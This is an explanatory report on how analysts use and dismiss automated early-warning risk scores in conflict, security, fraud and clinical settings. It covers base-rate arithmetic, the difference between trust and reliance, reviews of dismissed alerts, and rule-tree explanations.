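# Making automated risk scores understandable to expert analysts: rule trees, partly matched scenarios and adjustable parameters

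## What early-warning scores are and what analysts do with them

An early-warning tool is software that monitors incoming data and signals that a harmful event may be coming. The event can be a massacre, a break-in on a computer network, a fraudulent payment, an injury to a child or the sudden decline of a hospital patient. For each case, the tool computes a risk score, a number for how likely or how serious the event is. An expert then decides how to respond. Governments have worked on such tools for decades and still pay for them. In October 2026 the British foreign ministry told Parliament that it had put £6.24 million into a United Nations fund for crisis data (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

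### From data to decision

Early-warning tools work in much the same way in every field. They start with data such as news reports, server logs, card payments or blood pressure readings. Software or a human coder turns the data into indicators, which are observable signs, such as a rise in protests, that count towards the risk score. A formula combines the indicators into the score, and the tool raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. The analyst considers the alert alongside whatever else she knows, then acts on it, passes it on or closes it.

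*Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022) draws on eleven existing systems to set out what should happen after an alert. An analyst should write a short brief in a fixed format, someone with credibility should take it to the decision-makers, and they should debate whether to act. The analyst is therefore the first reader of the score and often the person who must defend it to people who have never seen the tool.

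Managers can also leave a country off a warning list even when its risk score is sound. *Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention*, a brief by the EU's own Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), describes the EU's process. It starts with a statistical ranking of countries by their risk of violence over the next one to four years, computed from public data on factors such as repression, inequality and infant mortality. The ranking cannot reflect very recent events, so staff add expert and intelligence assessments. Senior managers then receive a list of 20 countries and choose 10, weighing the EU's interests and leverage as well as the risk.

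### Checklists, rules and learned models

The score can come from an expert checklist, a set of rules or a learned statistical model. This choice determines what the system can show an analyst who asks where a score came from.

To make a checklist, experts write down the signs they would expect before the event. Someone then marks the ones present, and the score is a count or a weighted sum. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point interviewed 30 specialists about warning of terrorist attacks abroad and asked each for the five best indicators of a group's intent and the five best of its capability. On intent, 21 of the 30 named the group's own public statements. One interviewee distrusted the exercise. "We want the checklist of the five things we need to look for", this person said, along with a score that settles the matter, but different groups reach the same attack by different routes.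 The same interviewee added that the most telling signs are usually the ones analysts are least likely to see. If so, a checklist tends to fill up with visible signs that mean little individually, and a high count deserves attention mainly when many of them point the same way.

Rules state conditions and how they combine. An invented rule might raise an alert if protests have doubled within a month AND either the police have arrested local leaders OR an armed group has moved into the district. Such rules can be drawn as a rule tree, where each joint combines its branches by AND, OR, sequence or weighted sum, leading up to the score. The analyst can trace which conditions held. In computer security, Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, called this approach policy detection, since the designers decide in advance which behaviour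 is undesirable. He contrasted it with anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a given user as suspect. A narrow rule misses variants of an attack, but widening it to catch them also flags more harmless activity.

In a learned model people choose the candidate indicators and an algorithm sets the weights from past cases. The Early Warning Project, a joint effort of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, uses one to estimate the risk that a country will see a new mass killing within two years. By its definition, that means armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because of the victims' group membership. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) describes a logistic regression on more than 30 variables, with records of mass killing going back to 1960.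 Such a model multiplies each indicator *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ))

A penalty on large weights removes variables that contribute little. In effect, the model ranks today's countries by how closely they resemble past countries a year or two before mass killings began there.

A score based on resemblance is hard to explain to an expert who wants to know causes. Countries that have not accepted an optional protocol to the UN covenant on civil and political rights get a higher score, but the Early Warning Project cautions that persuading them to accept it would not necessarily prevent anything. An analyst who sees "protocol not accepted" among the reasons for a score may well conclude that the model is silly, even though the indicator is statistically useful.

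Larger models are even harder to interpret. VIEWS, a system from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, applies machine learning to data on past violence, economies, climate and political institutions, and each month forecasts conflict up to three years ahead. According to PRIO (2025), it correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024. That is a good record, but it doesn't help a desk officer understand why a particular country has moved up.

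### Who reads the alerts

What analysts can do with a score depends on where they work. A warning officer in an intelligence service can ask for more collection, issue a warning or wait. A conflict desk in a foreign ministry or an international organisation can put a country on a watch list, commission a deeper study, or propose mediation or aid. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, presents VIEWS-based forecasts to UN staff working on the Arab states as a complement to existing qualitative assessments and as a benchmark for policy. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025–26 edition) also lists questions for its users, including what explains a gap between the statistical results and what experts expected. A desk officer who disagrees with a score and looks into why is therefore using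 it as its designers hoped.

In other fields, the decisions are smaller and faster. A fraud analyst releases a payment, holds it or calls the customer. A security analyst closes the alert, searches the logs or disconnects a machine from the network. A child-welfare screener decides whether a report of suspected neglect leads to an investigation. A clinician goes to the bedside, orders tests, starts treatment or continues as before.

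These analysts also differ in how soon they find out whether an alert was right. The fraud analyst may know after one telephone call, while the conflict analyst may wait two years. If the conflict analyst acts and nothing happens, it is unclear whether the action worked or the alert was wrong. According to EUISS, when prevention works, nobody believes that the crisis was imminent. Analysts who rarely get a clear answer have little chance to learn from experience when to trust a tool.

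### The arithmetic of rare events

A hypothetical conflict desk watches 2,000 districts. In the coming year 20 of them will see serious violence, so the base rate (the share of watched cases in which the event happens) is 1 percent. The desk's early-warning tool flags 16 of those 20 districts, so its recall (the share of events it flagged beforehand) is 80 percent. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 districts that will stay quiet, or 5 percent.

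| | Violence follows | No violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 99 | 115 |
| No alert | 4 | 1,881 | 1,885 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

The desk receives 115 alerts, and violence follows 16 of them. Precision, the share of alerts that are followed by the event, is 16/115, or about 14 percent. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of quiet cases that the tool wrongly flags, the general formula is:

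precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here that gives 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), the same 14 percent. Most people guess far higher when they hear "catches 80 percent, wrongly flags 5 percent", because they overlook how many quiet districts there are to wrongly flag. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

Better recall would barely improve precision. If the tool caught all 20 violent districts but still flagged the same 99 quiet ones, precision would rise only to 17 percent. For half the alerts to be correct at the present recall, the designers would have to cut false alerts from 99 to 16, which means wrongly flagging 0.8 percent of quiet districts instead of 5 percent.

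Axelsson reached the same conclusion for computer security, where events are rarer still. He assumed a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that never misses can raise false alarms on only about one harmless record in 100,000. Lowering its detection rate from 100 to 70 percent reduces the share of real alarms only to 58 percent. But with 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2 percent of the alarms are real. Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, though the structure of the argument does not depend on them.

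A real desk faces a higher share of false alarms than the invented one. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* (2020) applies the model to the years since 1994, when about 1 percent of countries saw a new mass killing in any year. Treating every country with a risk of 4 percent or more as high-risk gives a recall of 71 percent and a precision of about 5 percent, or roughly twenty false alarms for every true one. A lower threshold would catch more of the killings but add more false alarms, and no threshold yields more true alarms than false ones. These percentages are rough because the test covers only 33 events, but much better results are unlikely for events this rare.

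### Why a good tool looks bad from the analyst's chair

By most reasonable standards the invented tool is useful. Violence occurs in 14 percent of the flagged districts and 0.2 percent of the others, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Analysts at the desk can look at 115 districts instead of 2,000 and still find four-fifths of those where violence occurs.

The analyst sees only the alerts, and six of every seven come to nothing. She never sees the 1,881 quiet districts for which the tool correctly raised no alert. If she handles ten alerts picked at random from the 115, the chance that none is followed by violence is about one in five. She could also close every alert unread and be right 86 percent of the time. Axelsson believed, though he ran no experiment to test it, that precision this low would quickly "teach" a security officer to ignore alarms altogether. The incentive to do so is plain enough,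 and it is only one of several reasons experts set scores aside. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of the same problem in computer security, notes that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

Overall accuracy does not help defend the tool. A program that never raised an alert would classify 99 percent of the districts correctly, while the desk's tool classifies 95 percent correctly. For this reason, the Early Warning Project rejects accuracy as a measure.

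Low precision can also be a deliberate choice. EUISS reports that the developers of the EU's model tuned it to produce false alarms rather than underestimate risk. That is defensible if missing a war is far worse than doing an unnecessary study. An analyst who does not know about the choice will see only a tool that is usually wrong.

One quiet year does not prove that an alert was unjustified or that the analyst was foolish to follow it up, and judging either takes many cases. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that the Early Warning Project's December 2025 ranking placed India fourth of 168 countries, with an estimated risk of 7.5 percent. Even for a country near the top of the list, then, by far the most likely outcome is that no new mass killing begins. Some false alarms also reflect real danger that did not lead to violence at the time. *The Currents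 of Conflict* (2025), a study of conflict forecasting, gives the example of northeastern Nigeria, where violence fell after the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015. The model's false alarms rose, and the violence later returned.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Research on automation gives reasons to be wary of trying to make experts trust a tool more, which is what its owners commonly think is needed when experts ignore it. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that a tool will help its user reach her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and has something to lose. An analyst at the conflict desk who ticks "agree" beside "this tool helps me see trouble early" is expressing trust. Reliance is behaviour, so if the same analyst moves a district onto the watch list because of an alert, she relies on the tool regardless of which answer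 she ticked.

How much people trust a system often differs from how much they rely on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other influences on reliance, such as saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. A child-welfare screener may doubt a high score and still open an investigation, because she would be blamed for wrongly dismissing the case.

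Analysts can rely on a score too much or too little. Over-reliance means following a wrong score, as when the desk sends its only free field team to one of the 99 quiet districts because of the alert alone, despite local reports that the dispute there has been settled. It also includes treating the lack of an alert for the four missed districts as an all-clear. Under-reliance means dismissing a right score, as when the analyst closes the alert for one of the 16 because the last six alerts were false alarms. Lee and See describe examples of both from industry and transport. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

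Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An analyst shows it when she escalates one of the 16 and closes one of the 99 after seeing that a single duplicated news report drove the score. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance behaviour and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A user can express high trust in a system just because it agrees with her. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they are weak evidence about warning officers or clinicians, but the distinction between trust and appropriate reliance applies to anyone.

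The desk's numbers show why trust is a poor target. An analyst with complete trust in the tool follows all 115 alerts, including the 99 false ones, while an analyst with no trust in it misses the 16 that come true. Trust that matches the tool's real performance, which Lee and See call good calibration, does not solve the problem either, because an analyst who correctly believes that any given alert has a 14 percent chance of coming true still has 115 alerts that look alike. To do better, she needs to see information that differs from one alert to the next, such as the indicators behind the score or the age of the data, and be able to check it against what she knows. The practical question for anyone who designs or judges such a tool is therefore which displays help the analyst tell the 16 true alerts from the 99 false ones.

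## Finding out why analysts dismiss a score

When experts ignore an early-warning tool, its owners should review the dismissed alerts before redesigning the display. The review takes some weeks of staff time and no new software. Owners often order a clearer display, which can be the right remedy, but it won't help if six alerts in seven are false or if analysts have already read the same news elsewhere by the time each alert arrives.

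### Reviewing dismissed alerts

In the invented conflict desk example, the tool raises 115 alerts in a year, and violence follows 16 of them. Suppose the analysts escalated 35 alerts and dismissed 80. The reviewers first have to decide what counts as a dismissal. The tool's logs should distinguish an analyst who closes an alert without opening it from one who studies the reasons for ten minutes and writes "disagree". Improving the detailed screen won't change the first analyst's decision, because she never saw it. The reviewers then draw a random sample of dismissed alerts for interviews, because analysts who picked their own examples would mostly choose the silliest alerts. They also include a few escalated alerts for comparison.

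Next, the reviewers should look up the outcomes of all 80 alerts, which is feasible at a desk this size. They should write down beforehand what counts as violence and by what date, and someone who has not seen the analysts' notes should judge the outcomes. Nobody at the desk acted on these alerts, so the desk's own prevention work cannot explain a year without violence. The reviewers should also recompute each score from the stored data, because analysts can seem stubborn when they are dismissing scores distorted by a broken data feed.

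If the analysts were closing alerts at random, violence would follow about 11 of the 80 they closed, the same 14 percent as for alerts in general. If it instead followed only 4 of those 80, and 12 of the 35 they escalated, the analysts raised the precision of what they passed on from 14 to 34 percent but missed four districts. Most of their dismissals were then good judgement, and the reviewers should concentrate on those four. A small sample of the closed alerts can't reliably distinguish these two cases, because even with 11 true alerts among the 80, a random draw of 20 would contain one or none of them about one time in six.

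The reviewers can use the critical incident technique for the interviews. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US government's health research agency, describes it as a semi-structured interview that helps people recall a past event, what they did and why. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024) provides a script that takes 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asks what the tool does and how much training the person had, then spends most of the time on one incident in which the person gained or lost trust in the tool. The questions include whether it was clear why the tool did what it did and whether the person worked differently afterwards. Interviewees also rate, from 0 to 10, their trust before the incident, after it and at the time of the interview, and say what they wish they had known.

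When reviewing a dismissed alert, the interviewer can show the analyst the alert as it looked when he dismissed it. She can ask what he already knew, what he checked, and what he would have had to write to pass the alert on. She should wait until he has answered before telling him the outcome, because otherwise he may explain the outcome instead of his decision.

People do not reliably report how much they rely on recommendations. In experiments reported in *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), participants who received more explainable AI recommendations said they relied on them more, but their decisions showed no such increase. The reviewers therefore need to check interview answers against the logs.

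Two people should then sort the dismissals by cause, working separately before they compare results. One alert can have several causes.

| Cause | Trace in the logs | What a better display can do |
|---|---|---|
| Too many false alarms | Low precision; analysts close alerts faster as the months pass | Little. The owners must change the threshold, the model or the data |
| Nothing new | The analyst was already working on the case when the alert came | Some. It can lead with what has changed, but cannot make late data early |
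| Contradicts expectation | The analyst's own estimate, noted before she saw the score, is far from it | A good deal, if she can check what drove the score |
| Reasons hidden | She searches other systems for the basis of the score, or calls the developers | Most of what is needed, if the reasons match the real computation |
| Duty to justify | She reads the alert and follows it up, but leaves the score out of her report | Part. It can supply sources and dates, but not a test record or a manager's permission |

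Some dismissals will fit none of these. Dorton and Stanley mention a mapping tool that coloured areas red, yellow and green. Its users believed the map but could not tell whether red meant to stay out or to go in with extra care, and they lost trust in it. A sentence on the screen explaining what red meant could have fixed that.

### What intelligence staff report

Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, collected 30 incidents from 29 US military and intelligence professionals who had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. The most common factors were explainability (whether the person could tell how and why the tool reached its output) and performance. Most incidents involved at least two factors, so a reviewer who records only one cause per dismissal will lose information.

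Dorton and Harper report early results from the naval side of this research in *Trustable AI*. They analysed nine stories, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. Explainability was a factor in eight of the nine, including all five losses, and usefulness was a factor in six. Errors or false alarms were a factor in three of the losses and none of the gains. Some analysts, though, said they could go on trusting the tool after an error because they understood the algorithm and so knew why it had gone wrong. One collector of signals intelligence came close to appropriate reliance by letting the tool point out things a person might miss but not depending on it to classify them.

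One participant described an incident on an aircraft carrier off Virginia. A junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat to the ship's tactical action officer, who nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The programmers had set the software to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The sailor did not know this, and the screen did not explain the label. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to regain it. The deliberate bias towards false alarms caused this harm because the user could not see it. Adding the words "worst case not ruled out" beside the label might have prevented the misunderstanding.

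Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the 30 incidents and found 27 instances in which someone else's dealings with the tool had changed the participant's trust in it. In ten of them, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to build the tool. In seven, participants judged the tool by the people who had prepared its data. One complained that the analysts labelling training examples were not allowed to answer "I don't know". Showing where the data came from would not correct bad labels.

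Participants chose incidents they remembered, so we can't infer from these counts what share of everyday dismissals comes from hidden reasons. The counts also concern trust, not reliance.

Even so, judging by the interviews, the most promising problem for designers to fix is that the reasons behind a score are hidden. Dorton and Stanley describe a system whose designers took the raw data off the screen when they added AI. Users had relied on faint signals in that data to notice what the AI was missing, and the developers put it back after users protested. Some experts may still be reluctant to use a system that explains itself. In Hood's experiments, experienced professionals were more accurate when recommendations were more explainable, but people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

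### Too many alarms and too little news

Health professionals have similar complaints about electronic alerts for sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of how these professionals see sepsis care. Only about half a dozen of the studies bear on electronic alerts, and a single researcher collected the data, so the review is more useful for identifying causes of distrust than for estimating how common each one is. Professionals who distrusted the alerts mentioned frequent false positives and the fatigue that followed, low precision, complexity, and algorithms whose workings they could not see. They said they would trust the system more if they understood it, which depends mainly on how it is displayed, and that direct experience, outside validation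 and recommendations from colleagues would also help.

The review also covers alerts that tell the user nothing new. Staff saw more value in predictions for junior colleagues than for experienced ones. They welcomed a prediction when the patient's data were ambiguous or when the alert recommended a specific action. An experienced nurse at the bedside has already noticed the patient's colour and breathing, so an alert based on the last recorded blood pressure may add little. Similarly, a tool built on last month's event data may report a rise in protests that a conflict analyst has already read about in the local press. Comparing timestamps will reveal this cause of dismissal even when the alerts are accurate. Designers can then put the newest indicator at the top, or hold back alerts on cases that the analyst is already handling.

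False alarms are harder to design around. Torbay Hospital, a 500-bed hospital in south-west England, adopted the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital* (Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson, 2014) reports that noticeably more patients then qualified for escalation, and that staff saw no good clinical reason for this. Staff lost faith in the score to a degree that the three writers, who worked there, considered potentially dangerous. In a snapshot audit, they found 46 patients whom the score rated as high-risk. They rescored them with ViEWS, a commercial alternative, which rated 36 as high-risk. They had no clinical worries about the other ten, and the hospital changed scores.

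The staff may well have been right, but the audit is weak evidence for it. The authors judged the safety of the change themselves and reported no outcomes for the ten patients. They rescored only patients whom the old score had flagged, so they could not have found anyone whom both scores missed. Their data therefore do not fully support their conclusion that the new score was more specific "without being less sensitive" (in this report's terms, without lower recall). Changing the score was still the right kind of remedy, because the staff's complaint was about which patients it picked out, and redesigning the chart would not have fixed that.

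### Scores that contradict expectation

Experts often judge a forecast by whether it looks right. In *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) ran a pilot study with four agriculture and food professionals experienced in predictive modelling. The participants explored a dashboard of food prices in European countries without being told how the model worked. The dashboard showed more information in each of eight steps, and the participants rated their trust from 0 to 24 at each step and explained their ratings. Unexpected results typically lowered trust. When the dashboard showed two countries whose prices had moved together, but the forecast for one diverged from the other's recorded prices, two participants' trust fell sharply. A third supposed that an event in one country explained the difference. The fourth decided that the two lines were not directly comparable and kept his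 confidence.

Four participants are too few to establish how common any of these reactions is. Ooge and Verbert also deliberately used a simple model, a curve fitted to past prices and extended five years ahead, and they acknowledged that better methods exist, so the two participants who lost trust may have judged the model better than the others did.

Analysts who discount surprising scores but also want to hear something new will dismiss an alert as redundant if it agrees with them and as mistaken if it doesn't. To check for this, reviewers can ask analysts to write down their own estimates for a sample of cases before seeing the scores. Where the estimate and the score were far apart, the reviewers can then compare both with the outcome. It also helps to display which indicators drove the score, because the analyst may find one that she had overlooked or one that is plainly wrong.

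Psychologists have studied a related reaction, algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperforms the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments in which people chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. One task was to use application data to predict how well MBA students would do. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts and errors chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. The analyst at the conflict desk has many chances to react this way.

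*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) later narrowed the claim, finding that lay people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People therefore do not dislike algorithms from the start, and the aversion seems to depend heavily on having seen them fail. Less encouragingly for warning desks, the paper also found that national security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

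Analysts may also dismiss a score because the event is hard to predict. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, found that when outcomes are hard to predict, people may reject even the best available algorithm in favor of a method that does worse on average but has a better chance of being almost exactly right. Wars and mass killings are very hard to predict, so warning desks should expect some analysts to reject scores for this reason. People are more willing to use a forecast if they can modify it, even slightly.

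A tool's owner can justifiably blame dismissals on aversion to algorithms only if outcomes show that analysts would have done better by following the alerts they dismissed, after allowing for the extra work from false alerts. In the 2015 experiments, the model was more accurate than the participants, who had little knowledge that it lacked. Either condition may or may not hold for analysts at work.

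### The duty to justify a judgement

An analyst may believe a score and still leave it out of her report because she cannot defend it. Dorton and Harper ask what a commander would think of an analyst who answered only ".79" when asked how she had reached her findings. In the United States, this is a formal problem because Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets nine standards for written analysis. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) restates these standards. The table applies them to a tool that displays only 0.79.

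| The analyst's report should | What a bare 0.79 leaves her without |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Which reports fed the score, and how good they were |
| Express and explain uncertainty | How much data lies behind the score, and how often such scores come true |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Which inputs someone observed and which the model filled in |
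| Analyse alternatives | What else could account for the same indicators |
| Show relevance and address implications | Who is at risk, and what might follow |
| Argue clearly and logically | Any steps from evidence to conclusion |
| Explain change or consistency | Why the score was 0.61 last month |
| Make accurate judgements | Which event the score refers to and by when, so that someone can check it |
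| Use effective visuals | Anything to show except the number |

The directive defines "likely" as a probability between 55 and 80 percent. If the score is a genuine probability in that range, the analyst can write "likely" and meet the wording requirement, but most of the table remains blank.

ICD 203 governs the analyst's report, not the software, so an analyst may still use an unexplained score as a lead and build the case from other sources. Her final report may not mention the score. An owner who counts citations in reports will then record the score as ignored, even though it prompted the work. The interviewer should ask analysts directly whether they have used scores this way.

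Blasch and colleagues turned the nine standards into a checklist for software, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table. An assessor rates a system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard, using criteria adapted from the US Department of Homeland Security's form for evaluating human analysis. One of their examples is a tool that sorts documents into topics and summarises them. It would earn a "good" for separating information from judgement if it linked each summary to the underlying reports and its documentation stated the assumptions in its data and model. It would score poorly on considering alternatives if it offered a single set of topics when it should have offered several because data were noisy or missing.

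For a review of dismissals, the nine separate ratings are more useful than their total. A tool with attractive charts and no sources could get the same total as one with poor charts and good sources, but an analyst could defend only the second. The scorecard also rates the whole system, whereas the analyst has to justify a single alert. A reviewer can instead apply the nine questions to the sampled alerts. The three cases that Blasch and colleagues worked through are hypothetical, though other researchers have since tested the scorecard in an experiment.

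British analysts work to comparable standards, which require their work to be rigorous, objective and auditable, among other things. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI fits with those standards. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). CETaS held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented outputs from a machine-learning classifier in a scenario about election security.

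The officials were generally more confident that AI could identify events than that it could determine causes. They trusted its output more readily when it was supported by sources that they could interpret and that did not depend on AI. The body that writes the assessment remains responsible for weighing the method's error rates, but corroborating the output manually can use up the time that the tool was meant to save. Hughes and colleagues caution that officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were observing them. The exercise also used only one made-up scenario, so it is better evidence of what officials want than of what they do under pressure.

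Hughes and colleagues recommend a plain-language assessment for everyone, with technical detail on request. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, an earlier CETaS study of machine learning in intelligence analysis, published in 2022, found that technical explanations tend to concentrate on the mathematics, and recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. An analyst writing a paragraph for a minister needs dated sources and a sentence she can defend, and a chart of model weights provides neither.

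### When dismissal is right

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who screen calls to the child-welfare hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from county records. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values into some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the model should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

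"Wrong" here means that the displayed score differed from the model's correct output, which could itself have been wrong about the child. The study covers one county, and the faulty scores were not randomly assigned. It is still unusually good evidence because it concerns professionals making real decisions, and because the researchers could compare each displayed score with the correct one instead of relying on the screeners' opinions. The screeners could also check the score against the allegations they had heard from the caller and the family's history, much of which they could look up.

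A manager who saw only the overrides might have concluded that the staff disliked algorithms and ordered them to follow the scores more often. More decisions about families would then have been based on miscalculated scores. The county's engineers could have treated the same overrides as fault reports. If a cluster of dismissed scores shares a data source or a start date, that is a reason to inspect the data before questioning the analysts.

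## Building the score as a rule tree and showing what drove it

When analysts dismiss a score because its reasons are hidden, the most direct remedy is to compute it in steps they can follow and show those steps on the screen, as a rule tree allows. If the score comes from a learned model, designers have to choose among several substitute explanations, some of which give analysts reasons that played no part in the score.

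### How a rule tree computes a score

A rule tree works from the bottom up. Each leaf tests one indicator and returns 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each node above the leaves combines the values beneath it into one. An AND node returns 1 only if every branch beneath it does, and an OR node returns 1 if at least one does. A sequence node returns 1 if events happened in a set order within a set time. A weighted-sum node multiplies each branch's value by its weight and adds the results. The root node at the top gives the risk score, which the tool compares with the threshold.

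The invented conflict desk might use three branches: tension, preparation for violence, and weakened restraints, meaning the loss of people or institutions that usually keep violence in check. One district looks like this in mid-April:

| Branch | Indicator | Finding | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | Protests at least doubled within a month | 14, up from 6 | 1 |
| Tension | Police arrested local leaders | Yes, in two reports | 1 |
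| Tension | Armed group moved into the district | No | 0 |
| Preparation | Recruitment drive, then an arms delivery within 60 days | Recruitment on 3 March, delivery on 10 April | 1 |
| Preparation | Public threats against a named community | None in the monitored broadcasts | 0 |
| Weakened restraints | Peacekeepers withdrew | No | 0 |
| Weakened restraints | Local peace committee stopped meeting | No report for seven weeks | Unknown, counted as 0 |

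The tension branch requires that protests have doubled AND that either the police have arrested local leaders OR an armed group has moved in. The arrests satisfy the OR node, and with the rise in protests the AND node returns 1. The preparation branch gives its two lines equal weight, so one positive and one negative finding make 0.5. The restraints branch is an OR node with nothing to satisfy it, so it returns 0. The root gives the branches weights of 40, 40 and 20:

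score = 40 × 1 + 40 × 0.5 + 20 × 0 = 60

The threshold is also 60, so the tool raises an alert.

A score of 60 is a points total, not a 60 percent chance of violence. An analyst who mistook it for a probability would describe violence as "likely", although violence follows only 14 percent of this desk's alerts. The screen should show the percentage of past alerts that were followed by violence next to the score, or at least avoid a percent sign.

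Designers also have to decide how AND and OR combine branches that return fractions. A common choice is to take the smallest value for AND and the largest for OR. Another is to multiply, as if the values were independent probabilities. Two branches at 0.5 joined by AND then give 0.25 instead of 0.5, which could easily decide whether a district reaches the threshold. Indicators of the same unrest are rarely independent, so multiplying usually needs a stronger justification than convenience. Sequence nodes depend on event dates. If the software stores the day a report appeared instead, a late report of the March recruitment drive would make it seem to follow the arms delivery. The node would return 0 and the score would fall to 40.

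The branches of this tree contribute 40, 20 and 0 points, which add up to the score, but the indicators inside an AND node don't add up this way. If either the arrest reports or the protest count proves wrong, the whole tension branch drops to 0 and the score to 20. Showing "40 points" beside each indicator would credit the branch with 80. Writing "without this, the score would be 20" is clearer and also shows the analyst which reports to check first. At an OR node, however, this wording can make an indicator look irrelevant when it isn't. If the armed group had moved in as well, removing the arrests would not change the score, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that they didn't matter.

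### What a trace of the rules leaves out

The idea of showing users the rules goes back to MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics. Hospitals never used it routinely, but its explanation commands are still a good model for a rule tree. When the program asked a question about the patient, the doctor could respond with WHY. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, where MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught an infection in hospital. WHY displayed the rule that depended on the answer and listed the conditions already established separately from the open one. A second WHY moved up a step to the larger question that the rule helped to answer. HOW moved down to the evidence for a condition. For example, when the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the result of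 a laboratory stain, it replied that the doctor had entered it.

On the district's tree, asking HOW at the tension branch would show the protest count and the arrest reports, and asking WHY at the peace committee would show that a confirmed collapse adds 20 points. Scott and colleagues also wanted users to be able to ask why the program had *not* reached a conclusion. MYCIN kept a history tree for this purpose, which recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. An early-warning tool needs the same record for an analyst who asks why there was no alert for the neighbouring district. It should store the values as they stood at the time, because later corrections to the data would otherwise change the explanation of an old alert.

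A complete trace can still leave an expert unsatisfied. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes an MIT program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could report that it had multiplied the dose by a factor because the patient's thyroid was underactive. But it mixed this with steps of internal record-keeping that would baffle a doctor, and it could not explain why such a patient needs less of the drug. The programmer had needed that knowledge to write the code, but the code ran without it. Medical students and fellows who tried the program in 1979 asked why it did things as well as how. They also found some of the wording unclear. One could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included kidneys that were steadily abnormal.

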